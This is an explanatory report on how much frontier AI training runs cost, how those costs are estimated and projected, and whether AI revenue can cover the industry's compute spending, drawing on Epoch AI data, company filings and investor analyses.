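# Will frontier AI training runs cost tens or hundreds of billions of dollars, and will investors pay?

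## What does a frontier training run cost today?

A large AI model such as GPT-4 or Claude is a mathematical function with billions of adjustable numbers. In a training run, thousands of specialised chips set those numbers by working through text, images and practice problems for weeks or months, adjusting the numbers a little at every step. Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations the run takes, counted in floating-point operations (FLOP). Developers have increased training compute because models have tended to improve with it. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks the inputs to AI, estimates that the run behind OpenAI's GPT-3 cost about $2 million in 2020 and that the run behind Grok 4, from Elon Musk's company xAI, cost about $500 million in 2025. Some industry leaders expect single runs of $10 billion, or even $100 billion.

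Whether they are right depends on how far the cost of a run will climb and whether investors will keep paying for it. The answer matters even to people who own no AI shares. If the strongest models need ten-billion-dollar runs, only a few companies and governments can build them. If investors stop paying, the growth in compute, which has driven much of the progress so far, will stop too.

### One model, three prices

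People who argue about the cost of a training run often mean different things by "cost". In *The Rising Costs of Training Frontier AI Models*, Cottier, Rahman and colleagues (2024) estimated three costs for GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023. The final training run, which produced the released version, cost about $40 million. Hardware for the model's whole development, including experiments, cost about $90 million. The chips, servers and network used for the final run cost about $800 million to buy.

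The $40 million is an amortised cost, which is the electricity plus the share of the hardware's purchase price that the run used up. Only a share counts because the owner could use the chips for other work afterwards. The $90 million is GPT-4's part of OpenAI's R&D compute, which is all the computing a developer uses to make models: final runs, experiments, failed runs and the generation of training data. The $800 million is most of the cluster cost, the full up-front price of the machinery and the buildings that house it. Cottier and colleagues left out the buildings.

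Inference, which means running a finished model to answer users or carry out tasks, is a separate expense. It uses much the same chips as training, so a company's total computing bill is a poor guide to its training costs unless the two are separated. The capital expenditure of the big cloud companies is an even worse guide to the cost of a single run, because it covers many clusters and includes inference.

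We need the amortised cost to judge whether a model earned back what was spent on training it, and the cluster cost to judge who can afford to compete or how much an investor stands to lose. Training GPT-4 used up a twentieth of its hardware's value, but somebody had to buy all of that hardware first.

### How the estimates work

Developers rarely publish what a training run cost, so Cottier and colleagues estimated it from its components. They studied 41 models released from late 2015 to the end of 2023, each among the ten most compute-intensive at its release. For each model, they looked up the price of the chip, then added the cost of the rest of the server and about 23% for the network that links the servers. Google does not sell its AI chips, called TPUs, so they had to estimate a price for them, which makes the results for Google's models less certain.

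The second step is depreciation. New chips do more computation per dollar every year, which makes the old ones worth less. Cottier and colleagues set the loss at 0.14 orders of magnitude a year, so a chip keeps about 72% of its value after one year and about 52% after two. They then charged each run for the value its hardware lost while the run lasted. They seldom knew the length of a run, but they could often estimate its chip-hours, the number of chips multiplied by the hours they worked. That gives:

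amortised cost ≈ value per chip at the start × chip-hours ÷ 8,760 × 0.32

Here 8,760 is the number of hours in a year and 0.32 is the yearly rate at which the chip loses value (0.14 times the natural logarithm of 10). As a hypothetical example, suppose a chip costs $30,000, including its share of the server and network, and is a year old when training starts. It is then worth about $21,700 and loses about 80 cents an hour. A 100-day run reduces its value by about $1,900, or 6% of the purchase price.

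The estimate also includes the cost of electricity, calculated by multiplying chip-hours by the chip's rated power, the fraction of that power it draws in practice, an overhead factor for cooling and power distribution, and the price per kilowatt-hour. On average across the sample, the chips made up 44% of the cost of a run, the rest of the servers 29%, the network 17% and energy 9%.

A quicker method multiplies chip-hours by the hourly rates that cloud companies advertise. Its estimates were about twice as large on average. Cottier and colleagues think it overstates the true cost, because large developers own their chips or negotiate private rates.

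For four models they also included the cost of staff. Pay for researchers and engineers, including their shares in the company, made up 29% to 49% of the total cost of development, hardware 47% to 64%, and energy 2% to 6%. The staff figures are uncertain because they depend on assumptions about how much of their working time the people credited on a paper spent on the model. For most of the models, the middle assumption was 20%. All three methods leave out the cost of training data and of the data-centre building, and the hardware prices exclude interest on loans.

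### 2.4 times a year, or 3.5?

The amortised cost of a frontier training run grew by a factor of 2.4 a year from 2016, with a 90% confidence interval of 2.0 to 2.9. Estimates based on cloud rental prices grew by a factor of 2.5 a year. Cottier and colleagues projected from GPT-4's cost of $40 million that the most expensive publicly announced model would cost about $1 billion by the start of 2027.

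That date is now a few weeks away, and the projection uses data only through 2023. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, a dashboard last updated on November 5, 2026, puts the growth in training costs at 3.5-fold a year. Over four years, growth at that rate would multiply costs by 150, compared with 33 at 2.4-fold a year.

Epoch AI does not show on the dashboard how it calculated the 3.5 figure, and its table of model costs still lists the older figure of 2.4. On the same dashboard, the training compute of frontier language models has grown 5-fold a year since 2020, and the performance that a dollar of AI chips buys has grown 1.49-fold a year since 2023. Dividing the first rate by the second gives an estimated cost growth of about 3.4-fold a year, close to Epoch AI's figure. The two series cover different years, so some of the agreement may be luck.

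Cottier and colleagues probably found slower growth because they measured a different set of models. Their sample goes back to the start of the large-scale era and mixes language models with systems that play games or make images, while the dashboard's compute figure covers only language models since 2020. Their sample also includes Google's models, whose chip prices had to be estimated. Excluding TPU-trained models raised their growth estimate to about 3-fold a year. Their figure of 2.4-fold a year is fair for the years up to 2023. Growth since then looks more likely to be between 3- and 3.5-fold a year, and the best-documented recent run is also evidence of faster growth.

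### Grok 4, and what came after it

xAI released Grok 4 in July 2025. Epoch AI estimates that the run took 246 million hours on H100s, the Nvidia chip that was then standard, and that it cost $490 million. The first route to that sum is short. H100s rented for $1.90 to $2.20 an hour, and 246 million hours at about $2 is $490 million. The second route adds depreciation to electricity, and also ends at $490 million. Epoch AI puts the electricity at 310 gigawatt-hours, at 8 to 20 cents per kilowatt-hour, so power accounts for between $25 million and $62 million of the total.

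The agreement between the two methods supports the price per hour but not the number of hours, because both start from the same figure of 246 million. Epoch AI derived that figure from what it knew about the previous model, Grok 3, and from an assumption about how far xAI had scaled up. xAI's public statements on the subject are vague.

If the estimate is right, Grok 4 cost about twelve times as much as GPT-4, which came out 28 months earlier. That implies costs grew roughly threefold a year, but the comparison covers only two models from two companies.

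Epoch AI's table of model costs ends with Grok 4, so costs for late 2026 have to be extrapolated from the trend. Starting from Grok 4's $490 million, seventeen months of growth at 2.4 times a year would bring the cost to about $1.7 billion, and growth at 3.5 times a year would bring it to about $2.9 billion. The hardware for runs of that size exists. Epoch AI estimates that the largest known data centre, xAI's Colossus 2 in Memphis, has the computing capacity of 1.5 million H100s. It could in principle supply all the chip-hours used to train Grok 4 in a week.

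### The final run is the small part

Cottier and colleagues assumed that developing a model, including experiments, takes 1.2 to 4 times as much compute as its final training run. Later evidence from company accounts suggests a much larger multiple.

Epoch AI's first case was OpenAI in 2024, which it studied using press reports of documents that OpenAI had shown to investors. The reported figures were $3 billion for training compute, $1.8 billion for inference, and $1 billion for research compute, a cost that OpenAI had spread over several years in its accounts. Epoch AI assumed two years, so it doubled the research figure and added the training figure to get $5 billion of R&D compute. It then estimated the cost of the final runs for the models that OpenAI released or announced over roughly the following year. The most important was GPT-4.5, for which it assumed 40,000 to 100,000 H100s, 90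 to 165 days, and $1.50 to $3 per chip-hour. The middle of those ranges gives a little under $400 million, but the low values give $130 million and the high values $1.2 billion, which shows how uncertain such estimates are. With the smaller models added, the final runs came to about $500 million, a tenth of the R&D total.

One company's spending in one year might not be typical. In January 2026 two smaller Chinese developers, MiniMax and Z.ai, listed their shares in Hong Kong and had to disclose their spending. Denain and Wu (2026) repeated the analysis for both companies in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*.

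| Company and period | R&D compute spending | Share that went to final runs |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2024 | $5 billion | 9.6% |
| MiniMax, October 2024 to September 2025 | $141 million | 22.6% |
| Z.ai, July 2024 to June 2025 | $216 million | 12.3% |

MiniMax's higher share depends heavily on its Hailuo video models, whose training compute is hard to estimate. Without Hailuo, the share falls to about 12%, which is a lower bound because Denain and Wu could not remove the cost of Hailuo's experiments from the total. They also warn that these are shares of spending, not computation. Chips sit idle more often during experiments than during a final run, so a dollar spent on experiments buys fewer operations. Even so, all three companies spent most of their R&D money on something other than the models they released.

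The price of training GPT-4.5 therefore understates what OpenAI had to spend to be able to train it. Some of the other nine-tenths would have gone to ideas that failed, and some will have helped later models, so it would be wrong to attribute the whole sum to one release. But a company that wants to stay at the frontier has to pay all of it.

### What the developers spend now

Anthropic, the developer of Claude, has given the best recent view of a frontier AI company's compute budget, because it had to publish its accounts when it filed to list its shares in October 2026. Compute and infrastructure cost it $8.945 billion in the first half of the year (EconoTimes, *Anthropic Filing Shows $8.945 Billion in Compute and Infrastructure Expense*, 2026). Most of that went to R&D, and less than a third to serving customers (Downing, *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D*,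 2026). For 2025, Epoch AI had used press reports to estimate that Anthropic spent $4.1 billion on R&D compute and $2.7 billion on inference. The two splits are not strictly comparable, since Epoch AI derived the inference figure from a reported profit margin, but R&D took the larger part in both years.

Anthropic's compute cost $9.9 billion in the third quarter alone, more than in the whole first half. *Anthropic compute costs climb as Broadcom backstops a $63bn chip deal* (Dina, 2026) puts that at 58% of the quarter's revenue, up from 48% in the second. Part of the increase came from higher prices. Anthropic bought about half of the quarter's compute, $5.0 billion worth, at short notice, and *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026) quotes the company as saying that this costs significantly more than comparable capacity under multi-year contracts.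 The Grok 4 estimate uses $2 per chip-hour, a conventional price when the estimate was made. A developer that needs chips at short notice pays more, so its spending rises faster than the amount of compute it gets.

These accounts also allow a rough check on the trend. Suppose R&D made up two-thirds of Anthropic's first-half bill, or about $6 billion, and final runs took the same 10% to 23% of R&D spending as at the three companies in the table. All of Anthropic's final runs in those six months would then have cost $0.6 billion to $1.4 billion in total. The shares come from other firms and earlier years, so only the order of magnitude is reliable. It is consistent with the largest runs costing around $1 billion, perhaps $2 billion or $3 billion. A firmer limit comes from Anthropic's whole bill for the half-year, including experiments and customer queries, which was below $9 billion. The company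 therefore cannot have paid for a $10 billion run in that time.

OpenAI's recent spending is less clear. *Anthropic, Adding It Up*, a series of financial commentary by capefearadvisors, cites a leaked audited statement that puts OpenAI's total costs for 2025 at $34 billion, with close to half going to Microsoft, its largest supplier of compute. The payments to Microsoft may not all be for computing, and the total does not separate training from inference.

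### DeepSeek's $5.6 million

The best-known dispute over training costs depended on these definitions. In December 2024 the Chinese company DeepSeek released V3, a model nearly as capable as the leading American models, and reported a training cost of about $5.6 million. A follow-up model made the company famous a month later, and investors became alarmed. On January 27, 2025, Nvidia's shares fell 17%, erasing almost $600 billion of its market value.

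DeepSeek's technical report calculates the number by multiplying the final run's 2.788 million chip-hours by an assumed rent of $2 an hour. The chips were H800s, a version of the H100 that Nvidia made for the Chinese market. The report states that the total leaves out earlier research and experiments. Epoch AI's $490 million figure for Grok 4 is the same kind of figure and uses nearly the same hourly price, so the two are comparable. xAI used almost 90 times as many chip-hours. Many commentators instead compared DeepSeek's number with the price of American clusters or with whole annual budgets, but DeepSeek's own figures on those measures would have been much larger. If final runs took 10% to 23% of its R&D compute, as at the companies above, the R&D behind V3 cost $25 million to $60 million. The 2,048 chips it trained on would have cost about $60 million to buy at the illustrative $30,000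 apiece.

Even with the comparison corrected, investors still have a reason to worry. V3 was cheap by any of these measures, and if a few million dollars of final training can nearly match the frontier, a billion-dollar run looks like a poor purchase. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, replied in an essay that month that costs regularly fall like this, and that developers spend the savings on stronger models because the extra capability is worth so much to them. Someone who can get last year's model for a tenth of the price will usually prefer to spend as much as last year and get a far better one.

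Amodei's reply has held up as a prediction of how companies would behave, though they could still be wrong to keep spending. In *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*, Josh You finds that OpenAI's compute spending has been growing 3-fold a year. Anthropic's has been growing 4-fold, from $433 million in all of 2023 to an annual rate of nearly $40 billion in the third quarter of 2026.

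DeepSeek also raised the harder problem of imitation. A follower can read the leaders' papers, train on the output of their models, and skip experiments whose results are already known. Denain and Wu reasoned that followers should therefore use a larger share of their R&D compute for final training runs, and they checked their data for this pattern. MiniMax fits it, and Anthropic has accused the company of extracting over 13 million exchanges from Claude to train on. Z.ai doesn't fit, because its share is close to OpenAI's. The data cover only three companies and the error bars are wide, so they can't establish how much research a follower avoids by imitating the leaders.

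## Will a single training run reach $10 billion or $100 billion?

The largest runs of late 2026 probably cost between $1 billion and $3 billion. If spending keeps growing, the first $10 billion run will likely come around 2028. A $100 billion run before 2030 is very unlikely. At today's prices, a 100-day run of that cost would need more electric power than all the world's AI data centres had at the end of 2025. Industry leaders forecast both sums for much earlier dates, and some of the confusion arose because they changed what they were pricing.

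### What Amodei and Aschenbrenner forecast

In August 2023, Patel asked Dario Amodei in *Dario Amodei (Anthropic CEO)* what Anthropic would do in two to three years, when its largest rivals were doing $10 billion training runs. Amodei answered without disputing the figure. A month later, in *Improving AI* (Amodei and Midha, 2023), he estimated that the most expensive models of the day cost about $100 million. He expected models costing about $1 billion in 2024 and several billion, "perhaps even $10B", in 2025.

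In April 2024 he told the journalist Ezra Klein that the models then in training cost closer to $1 billion, and that costs would move towards $5 billion or $10 billion in 2025 and 2026, according to The Decoder. Later that year, on the podcast of Norges Bank Investment Management, which manages Norway's oil fund, he spoke of models costing $10 billion or $100 billion in 2025, 2026 or perhaps 2027.

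His forecast to the podcaster Lex Fridman in November 2024 was about clusters rather than single runs. According to Data Center Dynamics, a trade publication, he guessed that most frontier companies were operating at a scale of about $1 billion, give or take a factor of three. He expected a few billion in 2025, possibly more than $10 billion in 2026, and ambitions to build $100 billion clusters in 2027. A $100 billion cluster is a much smaller step than a $100 billion run, because one run uses up only a small part of a cluster's value.

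In his essay series *Situational Awareness* (June 2024), former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner projected that the largest training cluster would grow tenfold every two years. In 2026 it would have the computing power of about a million H100s, draw a gigawatt and cost tens of billions of dollars. The cost would reach hundreds of billions in 2028 and more than a trillion in 2030.

Aschenbrenner's figure for 2026 was about right. Colossus 2 has the computing capacity of 1.5 million H100s, and the largest sites are close to a gigawatt. His figure for 2028, ten million H100s, looks too high for a single site. Epoch AI expects Meta's Hyperion data centre to have the capacity of 3.7 million H100s by January 2028.

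Amodei's early forecasts failed because they implied that the cost of a run would grow tenfold a year, about three times as fast as it did. The forecast he gave Fridman implied growth of a little over threefold a year, close to the real rate, but its starting cost was too high. GPT-4.5, which OpenAI released three months later, probably cost less than $400 million.

### Extending the trend

The simplest way to estimate when a training run will cost $10 billion is to start from Grok 4's estimated training cost of $490 million in July 2025 and apply the two growth rates from the previous section.

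| Growth in cost | $10 billion run | $100 billion run |
|---|---|---|
| 2.4-fold a year | end of 2028 | mid-2031 |
| 3.5-fold a year | late 2027 | late 2029 |

Halving the starting estimate of Grok 4's cost would delay the dates by only seven to ten months. An error in the growth rate would matter far more. We also can't tell from a trend line whether anyone will be able to build the hardware.

### From the price of a cluster to the price of a run

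According to Epoch AI's *The finances of AI*, a typical one-gigawatt AI data centre costs $38 billion up front and $0.9 billion a year to operate. If everything in it lasts five years, the up-front cost works out to $7.6 billion a year, and operating costs bring the total to $8.5 billion. A training run that occupies the whole site for 100 days costs 100/365 of that, or about $2.3 billion. At the same prices, a data centre that costs $100 billion up front would be 2.6 times as large, and a 100-day run on it would cost about $6 billion.

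Even if Amodei's $100 billion clusters had arrived on time, a 100-day training run on one would have cost less than $10 billion.

The five-year life is an assumption. Epoch AI's more detailed model, which gives buildings a longer life than chips and adds the cost of capital, also comes to $8.5 billion a year. The yearly cost rises to about $13 billion if the computing equipment lasts three years and falls to about $7 billion if it lasts seven. The table applies those figures to a 100-day run.

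| Life of the equipment | Run on a 1 GW site | Run on a $100 billion cluster | Cluster needed for a $10 billion run |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 years | $3.6 billion | $9.4 billion | $107 billion |
| 5 years | $2.3 billion | $6.1 billion | $163 billion |
| 7 years | $1.9 billion | $5.0 billion | $198 billion |

Estimates of the up-front price also differ. Epoch AI has elsewhere used $44 billion per gigawatt of server power, while Asterisk's *Can We Build a Five Gigawatt Data Center?* has an older estimate of about $30 billion. At these prices, $100 billion buys between 2.3 and 3.3 gigawatts.

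If a cluster lasts five years, a $100 billion run needs one that costs about $1.6 trillion and draws 43 gigawatts. Epoch AI's *AI energy use* puts the capacity of all AI data centres in the world at about 30 gigawatts in the last quarter of 2025. A developer could stretch the run over a year and need only 12 gigawatts, but its rivals would have that year to release a better model.

Both methods price only the final run and leave out experiments, staff and training data. The cluster calculation also assumes that the run keeps the whole site busy and that the developer owns it. Many developers rent instead, and so also pay for the owner's profit. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) reports that Anthropic has agreed to pay xAI up to $15 billion a year for all of its Colossus 1 data centre and part of Colossus 2, and suggests that the price may include a large premium.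 A run on rented chips could therefore reach $10 billion with less hardware than the table shows.

### What the budgets allow

Amodei's forecast of more than $10 billion in 2026 was almost certainly wrong for his own company. A run that expensive would have used more than half of the roughly $19 billion that Anthropic spent on computing in the first nine months of the year, and that total includes the cost of serving its customers.

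Other developers can spend more. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, testified that the company would spend $50 billion on compute in 2026, three times as much as in 2025. The Decoder reports that OpenAI plans to spend $32 billion on model training in 2026, around $65 billion in 2027 and nearly $440 billion in total through 2030. OpenAI could pay for a $10 billion run from its 2026 training budget, but the run would use almost a third of it.

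At the three companies in the previous section, final runs took between 10% and 23% of R&D compute. If they take the same share of OpenAI's training budget, they will cost $3 billion to $7 billion in total in 2026 and $6 billion to $15 billion in 2027. OpenAI could afford a single $10 billion run in 2027 only if it put most of that money into one model. From 2028 to 2030 the plan leaves an average of about $114 billion a year for training, which would allow $11 billion to $26 billion a year for final runs. A $100 billion run would take nearly all of an average year's training budget. These budgets are OpenAI's intentions, and it still has to find the money.

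Google and Meta are harder to judge because they don't disclose how much computing their AI laboratories use. Epoch AI estimates that Google owned about a quarter of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, and guesses that slightly under half of that served its AI laboratory, Google DeepMind. Google could probably carry out a $10 billion run that outsiders couldn't see in its accounts, but there is no evidence that it has.

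### Power, chips, data and delay

Epoch AI's *Can AI Scaling Continue Through 2030?* (2024) estimated how large a training run could be by 2030 if money were no obstacle. It examined four limits: electric power, chip manufacturing, training data, and communication delays between chips in a very large cluster. It concluded that runs of about 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP would probably be feasible by 2030, and that power would be the first limit reached, followed by chip manufacturing.

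A 2030 run of that size would take 400 times as much compute as Grok 4, which took roughly 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, and would cost roughly $196 billion at Grok 4's cost per operation. But chip performance per dollar has been growing 1.49-fold a year. If that continues, each operation will cost about a sixth as much by the start of 2030, and the run will cost about $33 billion. At today's cost per gigawatt, it would occupy a five-gigawatt cluster for about nine months. IFP, a think tank in Washington, also expects the largest clusters to need five gigawatts by 2030, based on American companies' plans. The physical limits therefore seem to allow a $10 billion run this decade, but not a $100 billion one.

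**Power.** Developers have found power faster than many people expected. OpenAI's data-centre capacity rose from 0.2 gigawatts at the end of 2023 to 1.9 gigawatts two years later. The size of the largest single data centre has doubled every seven months since August 2024, according to Epoch AI's *AI scaling*. The obstacle now is construction time. Epoch AI, which tracks construction through satellite images, permits and company statements, finds that a site takes about two years to reach a gigawatt. Companies must therefore already be building most of the sites that could host a $10 billion run in 2028.

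The end of 2028 is a more plausible date for a $10 billion training run than the end of 2027. Hyperion should have about two and a half times the capacity of Colossus 2 in January 2028, so it will probably draw no more than about 2.5 gigawatts, and a 100-day run using the whole site would cost less than $6 billion. To spend $10 billion on a run in late 2027, a developer would have to link several sites or train for longer.

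The computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter grows 2.5-fold a year, while the training compute of frontier language models has grown 5-fold a year. If both rates continue, the largest run's share of the world's AI computing power will roughly double each year. That share is still small. Epoch AI estimates that chips equivalent to about 16 million H100s were operating at the end of 2025. They could supply 140 billion H100-hours in a year, and Grok 4 used less than 0.2% of that. After five doublings, a single run would still need only about 6%.

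Chip supply is a more serious limit on everything else a developer does. OpenAI and Anthropic together used perhaps 15% to 20% of the world's operating AI compute at the end of 2025. OpenAI's computing power has been growing about fourfold a year, and the world's threefold. If the two companies kept up that pace, they would use about 80% of the total within five years. After that they could grow only as fast as the whole industry. For them to keep growing fourfold a year, the industry would have to more than double its capital expenditure every year, starting from about $1 trillion. Epoch AI considers that feasible only if AI begins to speed up economic growth dramatically. This is a strong reason to doubt the late-2029 date for a $100 billion run, which assumes that costs keep growing 3.5-fold a year until the spare chips run out.

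**Data.** Under the scaling rule that Amodei described to Midha, data and model size should each grow with the square root of training compute. Going from Grok 4 to 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP would then take about 20 times as much data. Nobody has 20 times as much good text from the web, so developers would have to use more images and video, or have models generate new material. In 2023 Amodei told Patel that he expected data not to be a blocker, because there are many sources of it and many ways to generate more. Developers have since come to rely heavily on generated problems and solutions, but it is still unclear whether that works at 20 times the scale.

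**Delay.** Before each adjustment to a model's numbers, the chips must finish their parts of the calculation and exchange the results. Adding chips makes each part smaller but doesn't shorten the time signals take to travel between chips, so beyond some size extra chips stop making the run faster. Epoch AI estimated the resulting limit on a run's size at between 3 × 10³⁰ and 10³² FLOP, at least 15 times the size of the run it thought feasible by 2030. Developers could raise the limit with different network layouts, faster links, or methods that process more examples before each adjustment.

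Epoch AI's *AI in 2030*, a report from September 2025, similarly concluded that growth in compute, investment and energy can continue to 2030. It lists a change in investor sentiment and shortages of chips or energy among the most likely reasons the trend might break. Fortune (2026) reported that Amodei has ruled out buying $1 trillion of compute a year in 2027 because a shortfall in revenue would bankrupt Anthropic.

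### Will the money go to reasoning instead?

A developer that can afford a bigger training run may still have better uses for the money. OpenAI seems to have chosen a smaller run for this reason in 2025. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) argues that GPT-5, unlike every earlier GPT, probably took less training compute than the model before it.

The two stages of training explain this. In pre-training, a model learns to predict the text in an enormous collection. In post-training, developers shape how the model uses what it learned. Until 2024 they typically used about 100 times as much compute for pre-training as for post-training. Then they learned to train "reasoning models", which work through a problem at length before answering. They mainly do this with reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts many problems, a program or another model scores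 the attempts, and training makes the successful approaches more likely.

Epoch AI estimates that these techniques let a developer reach the same performance with about a tenth of the pre-training compute. In its example, a model with $200 million of pre-training and $2 million of post-training could be matched with $20 million of pre-training and the same $2 million of post-training. The estimate is rough and based on limited data, and the saving varies by task. OpenAI could in principle have applied the new methods to a model as large as GPT-4.5, but it would have needed more experiments and more good practice problems, and it had little time because of competition. A smaller model is also cheaper to run for hundreds of millions of users.

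Other leading models followed the same pattern as GPT-5. In the two and a half years after GPT-4 came out, most of them used less than three times its training compute. Developers also trained much larger models, but those were often not the best ones. Meta's Llama 4 Behemoth, for example, did not clearly beat its competitors. This is a problem for extrapolating from each year's most expensive run, because a company has little reason to pay for the largest run if a smaller one produces a better model.

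The argument for renewed growth is that scaling up post-training is cheap only while it is a small part of the total cost. When post-training costs $2 million and pre-training $20 million, a tenfold increase in post-training adds only $18 million. The next tenfold increase adds $180 million. Epoch AI cites an estimate that developers could scale up reasoning training tenfold every four months. At that pace, post-training would soon make up most of the cost of a run, and tripling it would nearly triple the total. Epoch AI therefore expected the next major GPT model to use more training compute than GPT-4.5, unless a shortage of data or practice problems prevented it.

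That argument seems right about the direction, but outsiders can't easily check how fast the change is happening. Epoch AI has only limited data on the training compute of closed frontier models after early 2025. The developers' total compute budgets have grown several-fold since then, but experiments and inference may have used much of the increase.

Demand for inference is growing, and Epoch AI finds that it appears to be growing much faster than the capacity to serve it. The hourly price of AI chips rose by about 30% in the first months of 2026. Developers can't use the same chips to train models and serve paying customers at once, so training has also become more expensive in lost revenue. They have so far accepted that cost. OpenAI's planned $32 billion for training is almost two-thirds of the $50 billion that Brockman gave as the total for its compute in 2026, and Anthropic also puts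 most of its compute into R&D.

Reinforcement learning also makes a single run harder to define. Much of its computing goes into generating attempts, a form of inference, which Epoch AI notes is well suited to being spread over many places. A developer can do part of this work far from its main cluster, which eases the shortage of power at any one site. The developer can also keep training the same model for months and release several versions along the way. If a larger model generates the practice material for a smaller one, it is unclear whether the smaller model's cost should include training the larger one. A company could easily spend $10 billion on one family of models without any single run costing that much.

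## Can revenue from AI cover the spending?

Revenue from AI does not yet cover the spending. By the best-known calculation, the AI data centres built in the past four years need to bring in roughly $600 billion a year from customers. OpenAI and Anthropic together probably take in around $100 billion a year. But their revenue is growing much faster than the spending, and Anthropic now takes in more from customers than it spends on computing.

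### Cahn's sum

David Cahn, a partner at the venture capital firm Sequoia Capital, published the calculation in *AI’s $200B Question* in September 2023. He started with the $50 billion of AI chips that Nvidia was on course to sell each year. He doubled that to $100 billion because running the chips in a data centre costs about as much as buying them. He then doubled it again, to $200 billion of revenue, so that the company using the chips could keep half as margin.

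The first doubling is a fair approximation. Cahn originally described the extra dollar as energy, but in Sequoia Capital's *AI's $600B Question*, published in June 2024, he also counted buildings and backup generators, and he noted that Nvidia used the same ratio. The 50% margin is more of a choice, since a company that only wanted its money back would need half as much revenue. In 2023 Cahn applied the margin to the end user alone and left out any profit for the cloud company in between, but in his latest version the same 50% has to cover both their profits.

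We can repeat Cahn's calculation with current figures. Nvidia sold $107.6 billion of data-centre products in the quarter to October 25, 2026, an annual rate of $430 billion. Doubling that gives $861 billion, and doubling it again gives $1.7 trillion. Cahn prefers to use the forecast for the coming quarter. According to Xinhua's *Nvidia's Q3 revenue surges 103 pct as AI demand drives growth* (2026), Nvidia expects total revenue of about $130 billion, and data centres make up about 93% of its sales. Using that forecast raises the result to $1.9 trillion.

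| Date | Nvidia's yearly chip sales | With the rest of the data centre | Lifetime revenue needed | Yearly revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| September 2023 | $50 billion | $100 billion | $200 billion | $1 billion (OpenAI only) |
| June 2024 | $150 billion | $300 billion | $600 billion | $3.4 billion (OpenAI only) |
| June 2025 | $210 billion | $420 billion | $840 billion | $20 billion |
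| November 2026 | $484 billion | $968 billion | $1.9 trillion | over $90 billion |

*Thoughts on the AI buildout* gives the $20 billion in the table as the two companies' expected combined revenue for 2025. The table's last figure adds Anthropic's annualised third-quarter revenue to OpenAI's revenue as of March, so it is probably too low.

The fourth column shows the revenue that one year's chips must earn over their whole working life, though people often misread it as a yearly target. A yearly figure requires the total for all the chips now in use. *AI's $1.5T Question* (Cahn, 2026) puts that total at roughly $3 trillion since the launch of ChatGPT. Spread over five years, that is $600 billion a year, or $300 billion if no one earns a margin.

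Companies other than OpenAI and Anthropic also earn money from AI. Google and Meta, for example, use AI chips to improve search and advertising, but they don't report the extra income as AI revenue. We can't simply add the cloud companies' sales either, because some of those sales are computing bought by OpenAI and Anthropic. The gap is therefore smaller than $500 billion, but nobody outside the companies can say by how much. Cahn's requirement has clearly fallen relative to revenue, from about 200 times OpenAI's revenue in 2023 to about 20 times the combined revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic now.

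Cahn has changed his mind about some of this. In 2024 he thought that the chip shortage was over, that computing was becoming a commodity, and that buyers overestimated how well their H100s would hold their value. But chip rental prices rose in 2026. In 2025, Cahn argued in *AI CapEx Now Hinges on Deus ex machina* that only artificial general intelligence could justify the build-outs then under discussion. By July 2026 he was in awe of Anthropic's growth and saw a clearer way to earn the money back, mainly through AI that writes software. He now thinks capital spending has reached "unsustainable levels" even though AI itself has never been stronger (Cahn (2026), *Hope Amidst the AI Carnage*). Both can be true, because investors in a valuable technology can still earn a poor return if they pay too much for the equipment.

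### What Goldman Sachs argued in 2024

Around the time of Cahn's $600 billion essay, the investment bank Goldman Sachs published *Gen AI*, a collection of interviews and forecasts about the same question, edited by Nathan and Grimberg (2024). It gave optimists about as much room as sceptics, but many people know it only as an attack on AI. The headline of 404 Media's *Goldman Sachs* called AI overhyped, wildly expensive and unreliable.

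Jim Covello, the bank's head of equity research, argued that a technology costing $1 trillion has to solve very complex problems to earn an adequate return, and that generative AI wasn't built to do so. He said the early internet offered a cheap replacement for something expensive, whereas AI often cost more than the workers it was supposed to replace. He doubted that costs would fall enough, partly because so few companies can make the chips. He also expected competition to force companies using AI to pass any savings on to customers, so the technology would not make them more valuable.

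Daron Acemoglu, an economist at MIT, estimated that AI would raise American productivity by 0.53% and GDP by 0.9% over ten years. He combined a study suggesting that AI could transform about 20% of tasks, weighted by value, with another study's estimate that only 23% of those would be worth automating within the decade. That leaves 4.6% of all tasks. Earlier experiments had found average savings of 27% in labour costs. Multiplying 4.6% by 27% gives 1.2%, and since labour is only a little over half of all costs, productivity rises by about 0.66%. Acemoglu lowered this to 0.53% because some tasks are hard for AI to learn.

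Joseph Briggs, a Goldman economist, thought AI would eventually automate 25% of all work tasks. He expected costs to fall and displaced workers to find new tasks, and estimated a 6.1% gain in GDP. Goldman analysts Kash Rangan and Eric Sheridan added that rich incumbents were leading the investment and that capital spending was not unusually high relative to revenue.

Whether American customers can provide the $600 billion a year in Cahn's calculation depends on whether AI's gain to GDP is closer to Acemoglu's 0.9% or Briggs's 6.1%. American GDP is about $32 trillion a year, so Acemoglu's gain is worth about $290 billion a year and Briggs's almost $2 trillion. Customers won't keep paying more for AI than they gain from it. They therefore couldn't sustain $600 billion a year under Acemoglu's estimate, even if they spent the entire gain on AI, but under Briggs's they could and still keep two-thirds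 of the gain.

Covello's claim about complex problems has proved wrong. By Cahn's account, AI now designs chips and does battery research at the level of a PhD scientist. Acemoglu's forecast for the economy left out an experiment in which programmers saved 56% of their time, because the task was simple and he didn't expect the result to carry over to harder work. But programming then became the first big market for AI agents. Still, his forecast runs to 2034, and the data so far don't contradict it. Fortune (2026) reported in August that AI had produced no significant change in productivity, or in profit margins outside the largest technology companies.

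Goldman now projects more than $1 trillion of AI investment in 2026 alone, about as much as it had earlier expected over several years. It also has a stake in the outcome, because it stands to earn fees from Anthropic's planned share sale. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) lists Goldman first among the underwriters, the banks that sell the shares.

### The cloud companies' defence

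Sundar Pichai, Alphabet's chief executive, told analysts in July 2024 that underinvesting in AI was a dramatically greater risk than overinvesting. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta said in September 2025 that misspending a couple of hundred billion dollars would be very unfortunate, but that arriving late to superintelligence would be worse.

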